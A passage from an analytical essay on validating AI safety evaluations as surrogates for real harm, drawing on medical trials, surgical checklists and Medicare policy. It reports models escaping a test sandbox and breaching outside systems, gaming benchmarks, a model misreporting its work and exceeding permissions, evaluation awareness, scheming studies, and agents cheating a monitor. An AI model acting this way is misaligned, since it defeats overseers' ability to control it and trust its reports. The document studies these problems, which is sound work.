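| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
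| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

For sexual content, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on the test but worse in use. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 scored perfectly on the test although the rate in use had hardly fallen. Three of the 11 misses were for extremism, where no model failed any test prompt, so the score couldn't change. Without those three, the test was right about the direction in 16 of 24 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, random guessing would do at least that well about once in 13 attempts. This is weak evidence that the test predicts the direction of change, and it comes from one company's models.

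The scores also did not reliably predict which problems were most common. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the test prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content, but in real conversations it produced forbidden sexual content eight times as often as forbidden violent content. The rate in real conversations depends on how often users send difficult prompts as well as how often the model fails on them, and a test made of such prompts measures only the failure rate.

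Williams and colleagues propose a different test, called deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, stripped of identifying details, and remove everything after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and the grader counts misbehaviour across the replies. This method predicted the direction of change in 20 of the 27 comparisons, and in 12 of the 13 with larger changes.

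Deployment simulation was less impressive at predicting the actual rates of misbehaviour. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had worked about as well. Deployment simulation beat this simple forecast in 11 of 20 categories and wasn't better on average. It did better where rates had changed substantially, which is where a developer most needs a warning, beating the simple forecast in 8 of 11 categories.

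The largest error involved calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and they expect to be able to reduce those differences.

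Outsiders such as independent auditors could use the same method for a rough check without OpenAI's private data, though it would be less accurate. When the researchers replaced that data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, they correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would behave better.

This evidence comes closest to showing an individual-level association, but the releases weren't randomised, and the rate of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of the apparent changes may therefore reflect different users or updated instructions. The sample also excluded business customers and the company's coding product.

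The outcome was also a surrogate. The grader recorded whether a reply broke the rules, and nobody knows how many rule-breaking replies led to injury or fraud. Just as the cancer surrogates predicted each other better than they predicted survival, a test that predicts misbehaviour in use may not predict harm.

Rare harms are hard to detect with this method too. The researchers note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million, and they recommend other kinds of tests for such failures.

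### Evaluation awareness

Some people's blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it, so doctors also use monitors that patients wear at home. AI evaluations have a similar problem, called evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently.

Current models can easily recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from each type of conventional test as evaluations, compared with only 5.4% of records from real conversations. It seemed to base most of these judgements on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

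A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, so the researchers also examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote out before answering. In alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developers' intentions, it explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how somebody might be grading or overseeing it in 62% to 76% of alignment test cases and 0.12% of real conversations.

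OpenAI writes on its alignment research blog that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, citing work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own model o3. How much this awareness changes a typical score is still unclear, and the likely direction of the change depends on the test. A model with the goal of being released might behave better than usual in a test of its conduct, and do worse than it could in a test of dangerous abilities.

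Adding prompts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model recognises every test and answers safely whenever it recognises one. A developer could collect 100,000 safe answers from tests and still not know how the model behaves in use. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the rate of unsafe answers, but only for tests.

Deployment simulation reduces the problem because its prompts come from real users. On all three measures of awareness, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. Realistic simulations are harder to build for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running programs and editing files. A developer can't let an untested agent act on live systems, so another model has to generate the results of its actions. In a trial with records of coding work by OpenAI's staff, a third model had to distinguish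 real sequences from simulated ones. It picked the simulated sequence as real 49.5% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing. A more capable model might detect differences that this one missed.

These methods also rely on the reasoning models write out. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to conceal their intentions. Measured awareness could then fall because models had stopped mentioning tests, even if they still noticed them.

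### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 allow a limited check of what developers knew about their models before harm occurred. In July, several OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

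OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. Developers publish system cards for models they release, so the public had no evaluation score for this model to compare with its behaviour. The models involved were also operating under reduced safeguards, so their behaviour is limited evidence of how products on sale behave.

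On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. These breaches also happened during testing, so they aren't examples of a model that passed its tests and then did harm in ordinary use. They do show that a model can cause harm while its developer is still collecting the scores that will inform the release decision.

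The July incident also showed how an agent can undermine a score directly. That month, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's data for answers to the benchmark they were taking. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, later concluded that they seemed to focus more on how the test was scored than on stealing the answers. On either account, the agents were targeting the measurement as well as the task. If such an agent succeeds unnoticed, its score no longer reflects the skill the test was designed to measure.

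CyberScoop (2026) reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and that the company blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. These reports suggest that records of what models do during research may contain warnings that formal scores don't.

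But such warnings look more useful in hindsight than they were. Investigators who start from a breach and search backwards will usually find something suspicious. To judge whether a sign predicts serious incidents, they also need to know how often it appeared without one following. If 500 research runs contained the same sign and one led to a breach, an alarm based on it would have been false 499 times.

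OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is encouraging, but it concerns one known case. A proper test would also measure how many other incidents the safeguards miss and how often they raise false alarms.

The public account of the earlier weeks, when the behaviour first emerged, comes mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis didn't cover those earlier weeks.

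### Why incidents can't give a predictive rate

Like the drug failures described earlier, a handful of incidents can't show how the risk varies with the score. There are few leading models, and the rule of three applies to them as well as to prompts. If 20 models had achieved a certain score and none had later caused a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the risk per model would still be 14%. The count of incidents is also incomplete. In September 2026 OpenAI was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and said it might find more cases (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

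A second difficulty is that developers hold back models that do badly on tests, and studying more models would not remove it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, however, GPT-6.1 Astra behaved deceptively more often than GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

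OpenAI announced in late September that it had shelved the release. The decision prevented harm if the tests were right, but kept a useful product from the public if they were wrong. The model has no record with users that could show which happened.

In a larger invented example, developers test 100 models and release the 80 that pass, and 4 of those (5%) later cause a serious incident. The public record does not show how many of the 20 withheld models would have caused one if released. If 1 would have, the rate among them would also have been 5%, and the test would have no predictive value. If 12 would have, the rate would have been 60%, and the test would have predicted incidents very well.

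Medical researchers avoid this problem because they can follow every patient in a trial to the true endpoint, whether or not the surrogate improves. In the AIDS trials described earlier, they counted illnesses and deaths even among patients whose CD4 count hadn't risen. They can also record outcomes for patients who don't receive the drug, but a model that nobody uses has no outcomes to compare with its evaluation scores.

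Comparing only the released models reveals little about whether scores predict behaviour, since they all scored well enough to pass. When scores are close together, even a good test can appear unrelated to outcomes. Close scores are already common on AI benchmarks in general. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that the leading models' scores had become hard to tell apart on 29 of them.

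Developers should still withhold a model that deceives its testers, even though this leaves gaps in the data. Researchers may be able to recover some of the missing outcomes from random audits under controlled conditions, or from a company's internal use of models it doesn't sell. Internal use is less controlled than an audit, however, and the main model in the July incident was one OpenAI had never released.

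## Experiments that change an AI system and measure both score and outcome

AI companies could gather trial-level evidence from changes to their own products. They make such changes constantly and often run A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to the old or new version, so each change can serve as a trial.

### When a company could skip the A/B test

Schultzberg works out when a company could safely release a change based on its evaluation score alone. His running example is an AI agent that answers customers' questions. An automated judge scores a sample of its replies on whether they resolve the problem within company policy. The true outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human employee taking over or the customer coming back within seven days. The company has measured the effects of 200 past changes on both the score and the outcome.

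For a new change, the company measures only the effect on the score and then chooses one of three actions:

- **Ship** the change if the probability that it fails to improve the outcome is at most 10%.
- **Kill** it if the probability that it improves the outcome is at most 10%.
- **Test** it on users in all other cases.

In the example, the true R-squared between the two effects is 0.6. Past changes raised the score by an average of 0.5 percentage points and the outcome by 0.05. The best prediction for a new change is

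predicted effect on outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured effect on score − 0.5)

A gain of 2.94 points on the score predicts a gain of 0.28 points in the outcome. True effects vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, so there is a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or negative. The company can therefore ship any change that raises the score by at least 2.94 points, the surrogate threshold effect for this evaluation. It rejects changes that lower the score by more than 3.02 points.

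The table shows how the rule would sort changes if the association were weaker or stronger.

| True R-squared | Score gain needed to ship (points) | Shipped | Killed | Tested on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an R-squared of 0.9, higher than the 0.85 for disease-free survival in colon cancer, the company would have to test more than half of its changes. Most changes have small effects, and the company can't reliably distinguish a small improvement from a small loss by the score. A more precise evaluation helps by lowering the threshold. At an R-squared of 0.6, halving the random error in the score would lower the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points, and doubling the error would raise it to 5.18.

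The rule limits how often a shipped change fails to help, but not how much damage a failure does. That is reasonable for customer support, where a bad change worsens the outcome by a fraction of a percentage point. In safety, one shipped change that enabled a disaster would matter more than hundreds that slightly reduced everyday harm, so a developer would also need to limit the size of the worst errors.

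### Errors in the estimated association

Random error in both measurements lowers the observed R-squared in this example from 0.6 to 0.24, so a company that relied on the observed figure might abandon a good evaluation. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the evaluation's random error adds 1, so true effects account for four-fifths of the observed variance. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and error in the A/B tests adds another 0.09, so true effects account for only half. The observed R-squared is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

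The remedy is to subtract the known error variances before calculating R-squared. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. On average, uncorrected estimates were 0.37 too low and corrected ones were 0.03 too high. But a single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17, so even 200 changes would give a company only a rough idea of how well its score tracked the outcome.

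This correction works only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. They may be related if the company calculates the score and the outcome from the same conversations. Safety researchers could easily make this mistake by using one automated grader for both. When the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average estimate rose to 0.86, although the true value was 0.6.

An automated judge can also treat the old and new versions differently. Suppose a change really improves the agent's replies by 2 points, but the judge is 3 points less likely to mark a good reply as good when it comes from the new version. The score then falls by 0.25 points. Testing more replies only measures the wrong number more precisely. The bias could also favour the new version, for example if safety training gives a model a cautious tone that the judge mistakes for caution in substance. People would have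 to grade samples from both versions to detect the bias.

Pooling different kinds of change can produce an association that is absent within each kind. Suppose a company combines its records of rewritten instructions and replacements of the underlying model. Within each kind, a change's effect on the score is unrelated to its effect on the outcome. But the rewrites lower both measures by 3 points on average, the replacements raise both by 3, and the effects within each kind have a standard deviation of 1. R-squared in the combined records is then 0.81 because a change's effect on the score indicates which kind it is, even though that effect does not help the company choose between two rewrites.

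In a less extreme simulation, one class had an R-squared of 0.72 and the other 0.02, and pooling them gave 0.27. When Schultzberg applied the pooled rule to the weaker class with an error limit of 5%, 10.6% of the shipped changes failed to improve the outcome. He describes comparing benchmark scores across very different models as the extreme case of this problem. For example, if newer models score higher and cause less harm than older ones, that is only weak evidence that another round of safety training will reduce harm.

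### The rule hides its own failures

Once a company adopts the rule, it stops learning whether the rule works, because it runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores and ships or rejects the rest without measuring outcomes. If large gains on the score stopped helping customers, the test results could look almost the same as before.

Schultzberg simulated a case in which developers learn to raise the score without improving the service. From a certain date, changes with true score gains above 2 points brought less and less benefit to users. The company kept shipping about 19 of every 150 changes, and 31% of those failed to help, though the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. A statistical alarm that used only data from the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of simulations.

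He proposes auditing a random sample of the changes that the company would otherwise ship untested. The company runs an A/B test on each sampled change while releasing it, so the audit adds little time. When the simulated company audited 40% of such changes, the alarm detected the problem in 96% of simulations, at a median of 3.5 release rounds after the problem began.

AI developers could audit changes that pass a safety evaluation in much the same way, at least for common harms. Auditing changes that fail is harder to justify. A company can show some customers a version it expects to be slightly less helpful, but it shouldn't give users a model it expects to be dangerous just to test the evaluation.

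### Headlines and clicks

Schultzberg's only real data come from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. He used 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

The ratings predicted almost nothing, with an R-squared of 0.023 after the correction for noise, although both measurements were fairly precise. Under the rule, a headline could ship untested only if it gained at least 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes had to go to an A/B test. Schultzberg also looked at ten types of headline change separately, but with 9 to 27 examples of each, he couldn't establish an association for any of them.

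This is a weak test of whether AI evaluations can predict outcomes, because the judge scored clarity while the outcome was clicks. A headline can attract clicks by hiding the point of the article, which is the opposite of what the judge rewarded. Rewriting a headline also isn't a change to an AI system. The result shows that the rule prevents changes from shipping on a score with no predictive value. Schultzberg cites recent work on customer-support agents that compares automated scores with business results across versions of a product, so better data may follow.

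### Replacing the users with a language model

Even an A/B test takes time and exposes people to versions that may be worse, so some researchers ask a language model to predict how people would respond. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat the simulated response as a surrogate for the human one. They show that it can reveal the true effect of a change under two conditions:

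- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same characteristics and the same simulated response, knowing which version they saw gives no further information about their real response. This is Prentice's independence condition.
- **Comparability.** The relationship between simulated and real responses is the same in the new experiment as in the human data used to estimate it.

The model doesn't have to imitate people accurately. If it always predicts twice as many clicks as people make, researchers can learn this from earlier human data and correct for it, a step called calibration.

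Persson and colleagues tested the method on 417 Upworthy experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Readers clicked on the questions 0.116 percentage points less often. In GPT-4o-mini's predictions, the difference was 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Two flexible calibration methods raised this to 0.072 and 0.079 points. Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods closed the gap, because chance could explain what remained, but both estimates were still about a third too small.

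The same small model thus recovered part of a real effect when asked about clicks, but its clarity ratings had almost no association with clicks. The two analyses used different headlines and measured different things, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a score is more likely to work if it targets the outcome directly.

Researchers can test the surrogacy condition on past changes for which they have human responses. A failed test refutes the condition, but passing doesn't show that it will hold for the next change. Persson and colleagues conclude that experiments on simulated people are correct "only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to justify for new kinds of treatment, where simulation would save the most. They recommend a small human trial when a wrong decision would have serious consequences or the treatment is unfamiliar. Both are often true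 in AI safety, where testers already use language models to simulate users.

### Training models not to scheme

The Spotify papers at least measured something that people did. Experiments on safety training usually check one test against another.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means secretly pursuing a different aim while appearing to cooperate. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. The 26 evaluations covered more than 180 scenarios unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in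 o4-mini.

The researchers couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness caused part of this fall. The models often wrote in their reasoning that somebody might be testing them, and further experiments showed that this belief itself made covert actions less common.

o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, so awareness of being tested could account for the whole fall only if it prevented about 97% of the covert actions the model would otherwise have taken. That is possible, but models don't always consider whether they are being tested while they work, so awareness more plausibly explains some of the fall than all of it. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if the training itself caused it, but most of it would disappear if awareness did.

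The final measure, covert action in invented scenarios, was a second surrogate because such action harms nobody. The study didn't randomly assign people to the original or the retrained model and compare the resulting harm. It also tested one training method on two models, which would give a trial-level analysis only two data points even if the outcome data were perfect.

Training a model against a monitor, a system that watches for misbehaviour, carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

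### Training methods found by automated researchers

A much larger experiment appeared in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to invent and test training methods. Each run had five agents working in parallel for up to 48 hours on one failure in a small open model. The ten failures were:

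- sycophancy;
- compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards);
- obedience to instructions hidden in documents or other data;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- claims that a given source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- violations of privacy;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- concealing uncertainty.

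The agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. This discouraged the agents from exploiting a weakness in a single test. The precaution was worthwhile because when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

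For each failure, Chen and colleagues then used a benchmark that they had kept hidden from the agents during the search. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. Some hidden tests were more demanding than others. For obedience to hidden instructions, the agents had worked with question-and-answer tests, while the hidden benchmark required the model to use tools. For power seeking, the hidden test consisted of new games from a benchmark the agents had already used.

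The researchers also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays the user while a judge model grades the worst behaviour in the conversation. They had not used audit results to select methods in these experiments, so the audits were the most independent check. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

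These checks make it unlikely that the agents had only found tricks for particular benchmarks, but each check was itself a surrogate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are "only proxies for deployment misalignment". In the audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played the user and judged the answers, and the agents that designed the training were also Claude models. If these models overlook the same kind of flaw, the training could leave it in place without the audits detecting it. Persson's comparability condition is also untested here, since nobody knows whether simulated users draw out the same behaviour as real ones.

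The study was not very sensitive to side effects. A method failed the capability check only if it clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The instruction-following test had 200 items, so the check could miss a drop of about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on this test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass the check, but ten declines out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a method has no side effects, as it would be in a drug trial with the same sensitivity.

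The agents also sometimes tried to raise a score without improving the model. The researchers' monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed others. Even without cheating, the top score among roughly 150 competing methods is partly luck, which is why the hidden benchmark and the audits matter.

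A further experiment had less of this independence. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using the Petri audit itself as the score to improve. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The researchers rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness or made the model refuse harmless requests. Still, a high audit score, like a high benchmark score, is less informative once someone has optimised for it.

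*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could fail even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Many of the research tasks are hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by choosing failures with established benchmarks, so that a method's success doesn't depend on a person's impression of the work. But an error in the benchmarks, or a weak link between benchmark scores and harm, would affect every method the agents produced.

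The number of interventions is this study's most promising feature for validation. Medical researchers had 18 trials for the colon cancer analysis, while the automated researchers produced over 1,600 training methods at about $4 an hour for each agent. Audit results also tended to improve as benchmark scores rose, which is a step towards trial-level association, although both measures are surrogates. The methods for a given failure were often similar enough to form a plausible intervention class. For example, 98% of those for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If researchers could measure how a few dozen such methods affected real users, they could do the kind of analysis Schultzberg describes, though the result might not apply to other kinds of training.

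## Could policy adoption be validated as a surrogate?

A developer can try dozens of changes to a model in a month, but legislatures rarely pass laws on advanced AI, and those laws usually apply to every large developer at once. Researchers therefore have to use natural experiments to find out whether a policy prevents harm. In these, a policy starts in some places or at some dates but not others, for reasons outside the researchers' control. Adoption of the policy is the surrogate, and reduced harm is the true endpoint. Researchers have measured both in two well-studied cases from health care.

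### The surgical safety checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, and researchers turned them into a 19-item checklist. The operating team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Team members confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and that no sponge is missing.

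In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The fall in deaths was clear at the four hospitals in poorer countries (2.1% to 1.0%), but chance could explain it at the four in richer ones (0.9% to 0.6%). The study compares the same operating rooms at two different times, without randomisation.

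The researchers also recorded how often staff took six basic safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. If these steps prevented complications, complications should have fallen most in the hospitals that improved most on the steps.

| Hospital | Patients who received all six steps, before → after | Patients with complications, before → after |
|---|---|---|
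| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

They did not. The correlation between the two changes is −0.39, or about −0.07 without hospital 5. Eight hospitals are too few for a reliable estimate, and the combined measure misses some real improvements. Staff at hospital 5 hardly ever formally checked the patient's airway, so their combined score stayed at zero even though the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%. Surgical wound infections there fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

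The result at Hospital 1 is harder to explain, because its staff already took nearly all the steps, yet complications still fell by 40%. The team briefings that came with the checklist may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure how often they took place. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were part of a study.

### Ontario's mandate

The checklist spread quickly after these results. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, with an odds ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03).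 The complication rate hardly changed, going from 3.86% to 3.82%.

Complications fell significantly at six of the 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three. About five would show a significant change by chance alone. A case study of any of the six could have presented the checklist as a local success.

Ontario's hospitals reported that they used the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. But The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* quotes Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, as saying that the policy probably failed because the checklist "was not actually used". He cited a British study in which observers found 55% compliance with checks before surgery and 9% with checks after it.

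Other studies have found similar gaps. Hospitals in Colorado described the checklist as standard practice, but Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues judged compliance inadequate after trained staff recorded 854 uses of it at ten hospitals (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). According to the review *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, teams start the checklist in over 90% of operations, but the share who finish it varies widely. A hospital that counts every checklist its teams start could therefore report very high compliance in good faith, even if many checklists are left unfinished.

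Supporters of the checklist made further objections in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* Two of the four writers had led Toronto's part of the WHO study. The four point out that nobody audited Ontario's figures and that many hospitals had only just started using the checklist. They contrast Ontario with Scotland, where the health service monitored the checklist's use and surgical deaths fell over the next three years, although Scotland had no control group either.

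They also mistakenly interpret a P value of 0.07 as 93% confidence that about 70 people died because surgeons didn't use the checklist. A P value measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Their complaint about timing, which Leape shared, is also hard to reconcile with the WHO study, whose researchers resumed collecting data in the first week of checklist use and still found a large benefit.

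Incomplete use could nevertheless explain the Ontario result. Deaths fell by a third at the rich-country hospitals in the WHO study. If the checklist worked as well in Ontario when teams completed it, but they did so in only 39% of operations, the figure Urbach and colleagues cite from a Dutch hospital, and patients in the other operations gained nothing, deaths would fall by about 13%. The estimated fall was about 9%, with a confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The data therefore fit a useful checklist that teams usually didn't complete about as well as they fit a useless one. They do rule out that the mandate halved deaths.

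Comparing operations with and without a completed checklist would not settle the question. At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% from their earlier level among patients whose teams completed the checklist and rose by 57% among those whose teams didn't use it. Urbach and colleagues attribute much of the increase to selection. Teams are probably most likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when patients are already more likely to die.

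### Fewer readmissions, perhaps more deaths

Ontario's mandate may have failed because staff didn't change what they did. The US Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program clearly had an effect, but researchers still disagree about whether it increased deaths. Medicare announced the programme in 2010, and since October 2012 it has paid less to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of going home. The cut can reach 3% of normal payments, Healthcare Dive reports. The programme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and it uses readmission as a sign of poor care.

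Readmissions did fall. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) found that the adjusted rate for heart failure had been flat, then dropped by 0.085 percentage points a month between the program's announcement and its first penalties.

But a hospital can also lower its readmission rate by turning away patients who need a bed, and patients who die at home can't be readmitted. There was particular reason to worry about heart failure because lower readmission rates for this disease had historically gone with higher mortality, as Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2018) note in *National Heart Failure Mortality Trends under Medicare Readmissions Reduction Program*.

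Several studies found that deaths increased. One covered 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals, according to Cardiovascular Business. After the penalties began, the 30-day readmission rate fell from 20% to 18.4%, but the 30-day death rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6% and the one-year death rate from 31.3% to 36.3%. Another study, of over 8 million hospital stays, found that the death rate in the month after discharge rose by 0.22 percentage points after the announcement among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

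Khera and colleagues examined about 4 million hospital stays for heart failure between 2006 and 2014 and disagreed about the cause. Deaths after discharge did rise, but the increase had begun by 2007, three years before Medicare announced the programme, and it did not steepen significantly at the announcement or when the penalties began. RevCycleIntelligence cites another analysis in the programme's favour, which found a weak tendency for deaths to fall more at hospitals where readmissions fell more.

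The two sides' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. In Khera and colleagues' data, the trend in heart failure deaths steepened by 0.006 percentage points a month after the announcement, with a confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.015. Over the 30 months before the penalties began, this adds up to 0.18 points, or about 800 extra deaths a year at the study's number of stays. The interval runs from nearly 300 fewer deaths a year to about 2,000 more. The lack of statistical significance therefore doesn't prove that the programme was harmless.

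The correlation across hospitals can't prove that either. Khera and colleagues mention the worry that some hospitals adopted harmful practices without reducing readmissions. If such practices raised deaths at every hospital, those with the largest falls in readmissions could still have done better on mortality than the rest.

The dispute is mostly about what would have happened without the programme. The programme started on the same dates nationwide, so researchers had to extend the earlier trend and compare it with what followed. The harm is unproven, but readmission can't count as a validated surrogate for survival in heart failure.

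### From adoption to outcome

A policy prevents harm through a series of steps, each of which needs its own evidence. A government or company adopts the policy, the people it covers comply, their compliance changes what they do, and that change improves outcomes.

| Link | Surgical checklist | Readmissions programme | Frontier-AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 101 Ontario hospitals gave their starting dates | Medicare announced it in 2010 | The text of a law or company framework |
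| Compliance | Over 98% by the hospitals' own count; observers elsewhere saw much less | Medicare calculates the penalties itself | Published documents, plus reports that only the state sees |
| Changed practice | Antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83% in the WHO study; **not measured** in Ontario | Readmissions fell | Longer tests, delayed releases, tighter limits on agents; **mostly visible only inside companies** |
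| Changed outcome | Deaths roughly halved in the WHO study; no clear change in Ontario | Heart failure deaths **in dispute** | Partly countable for fraud and break-ins; **no observed cases** of the worst harms |

In Ontario the doubt starts with compliance itself, whereas in the readmissions programme practice did change and the doubt is about what followed. Sometimes a penalty doesn't improve even the outcome it targets. The review *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* describes a study of 618 hospitals in which two other Medicare payment schemes did not reduce hospital-acquired infections.

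A funder who counts adopted policies as milestones assumes that every later link holds. That assumption may be reasonable for some policies and wrong for others, and the funder can't tell which from the number adopted.

### How much of the chain is visible in AI

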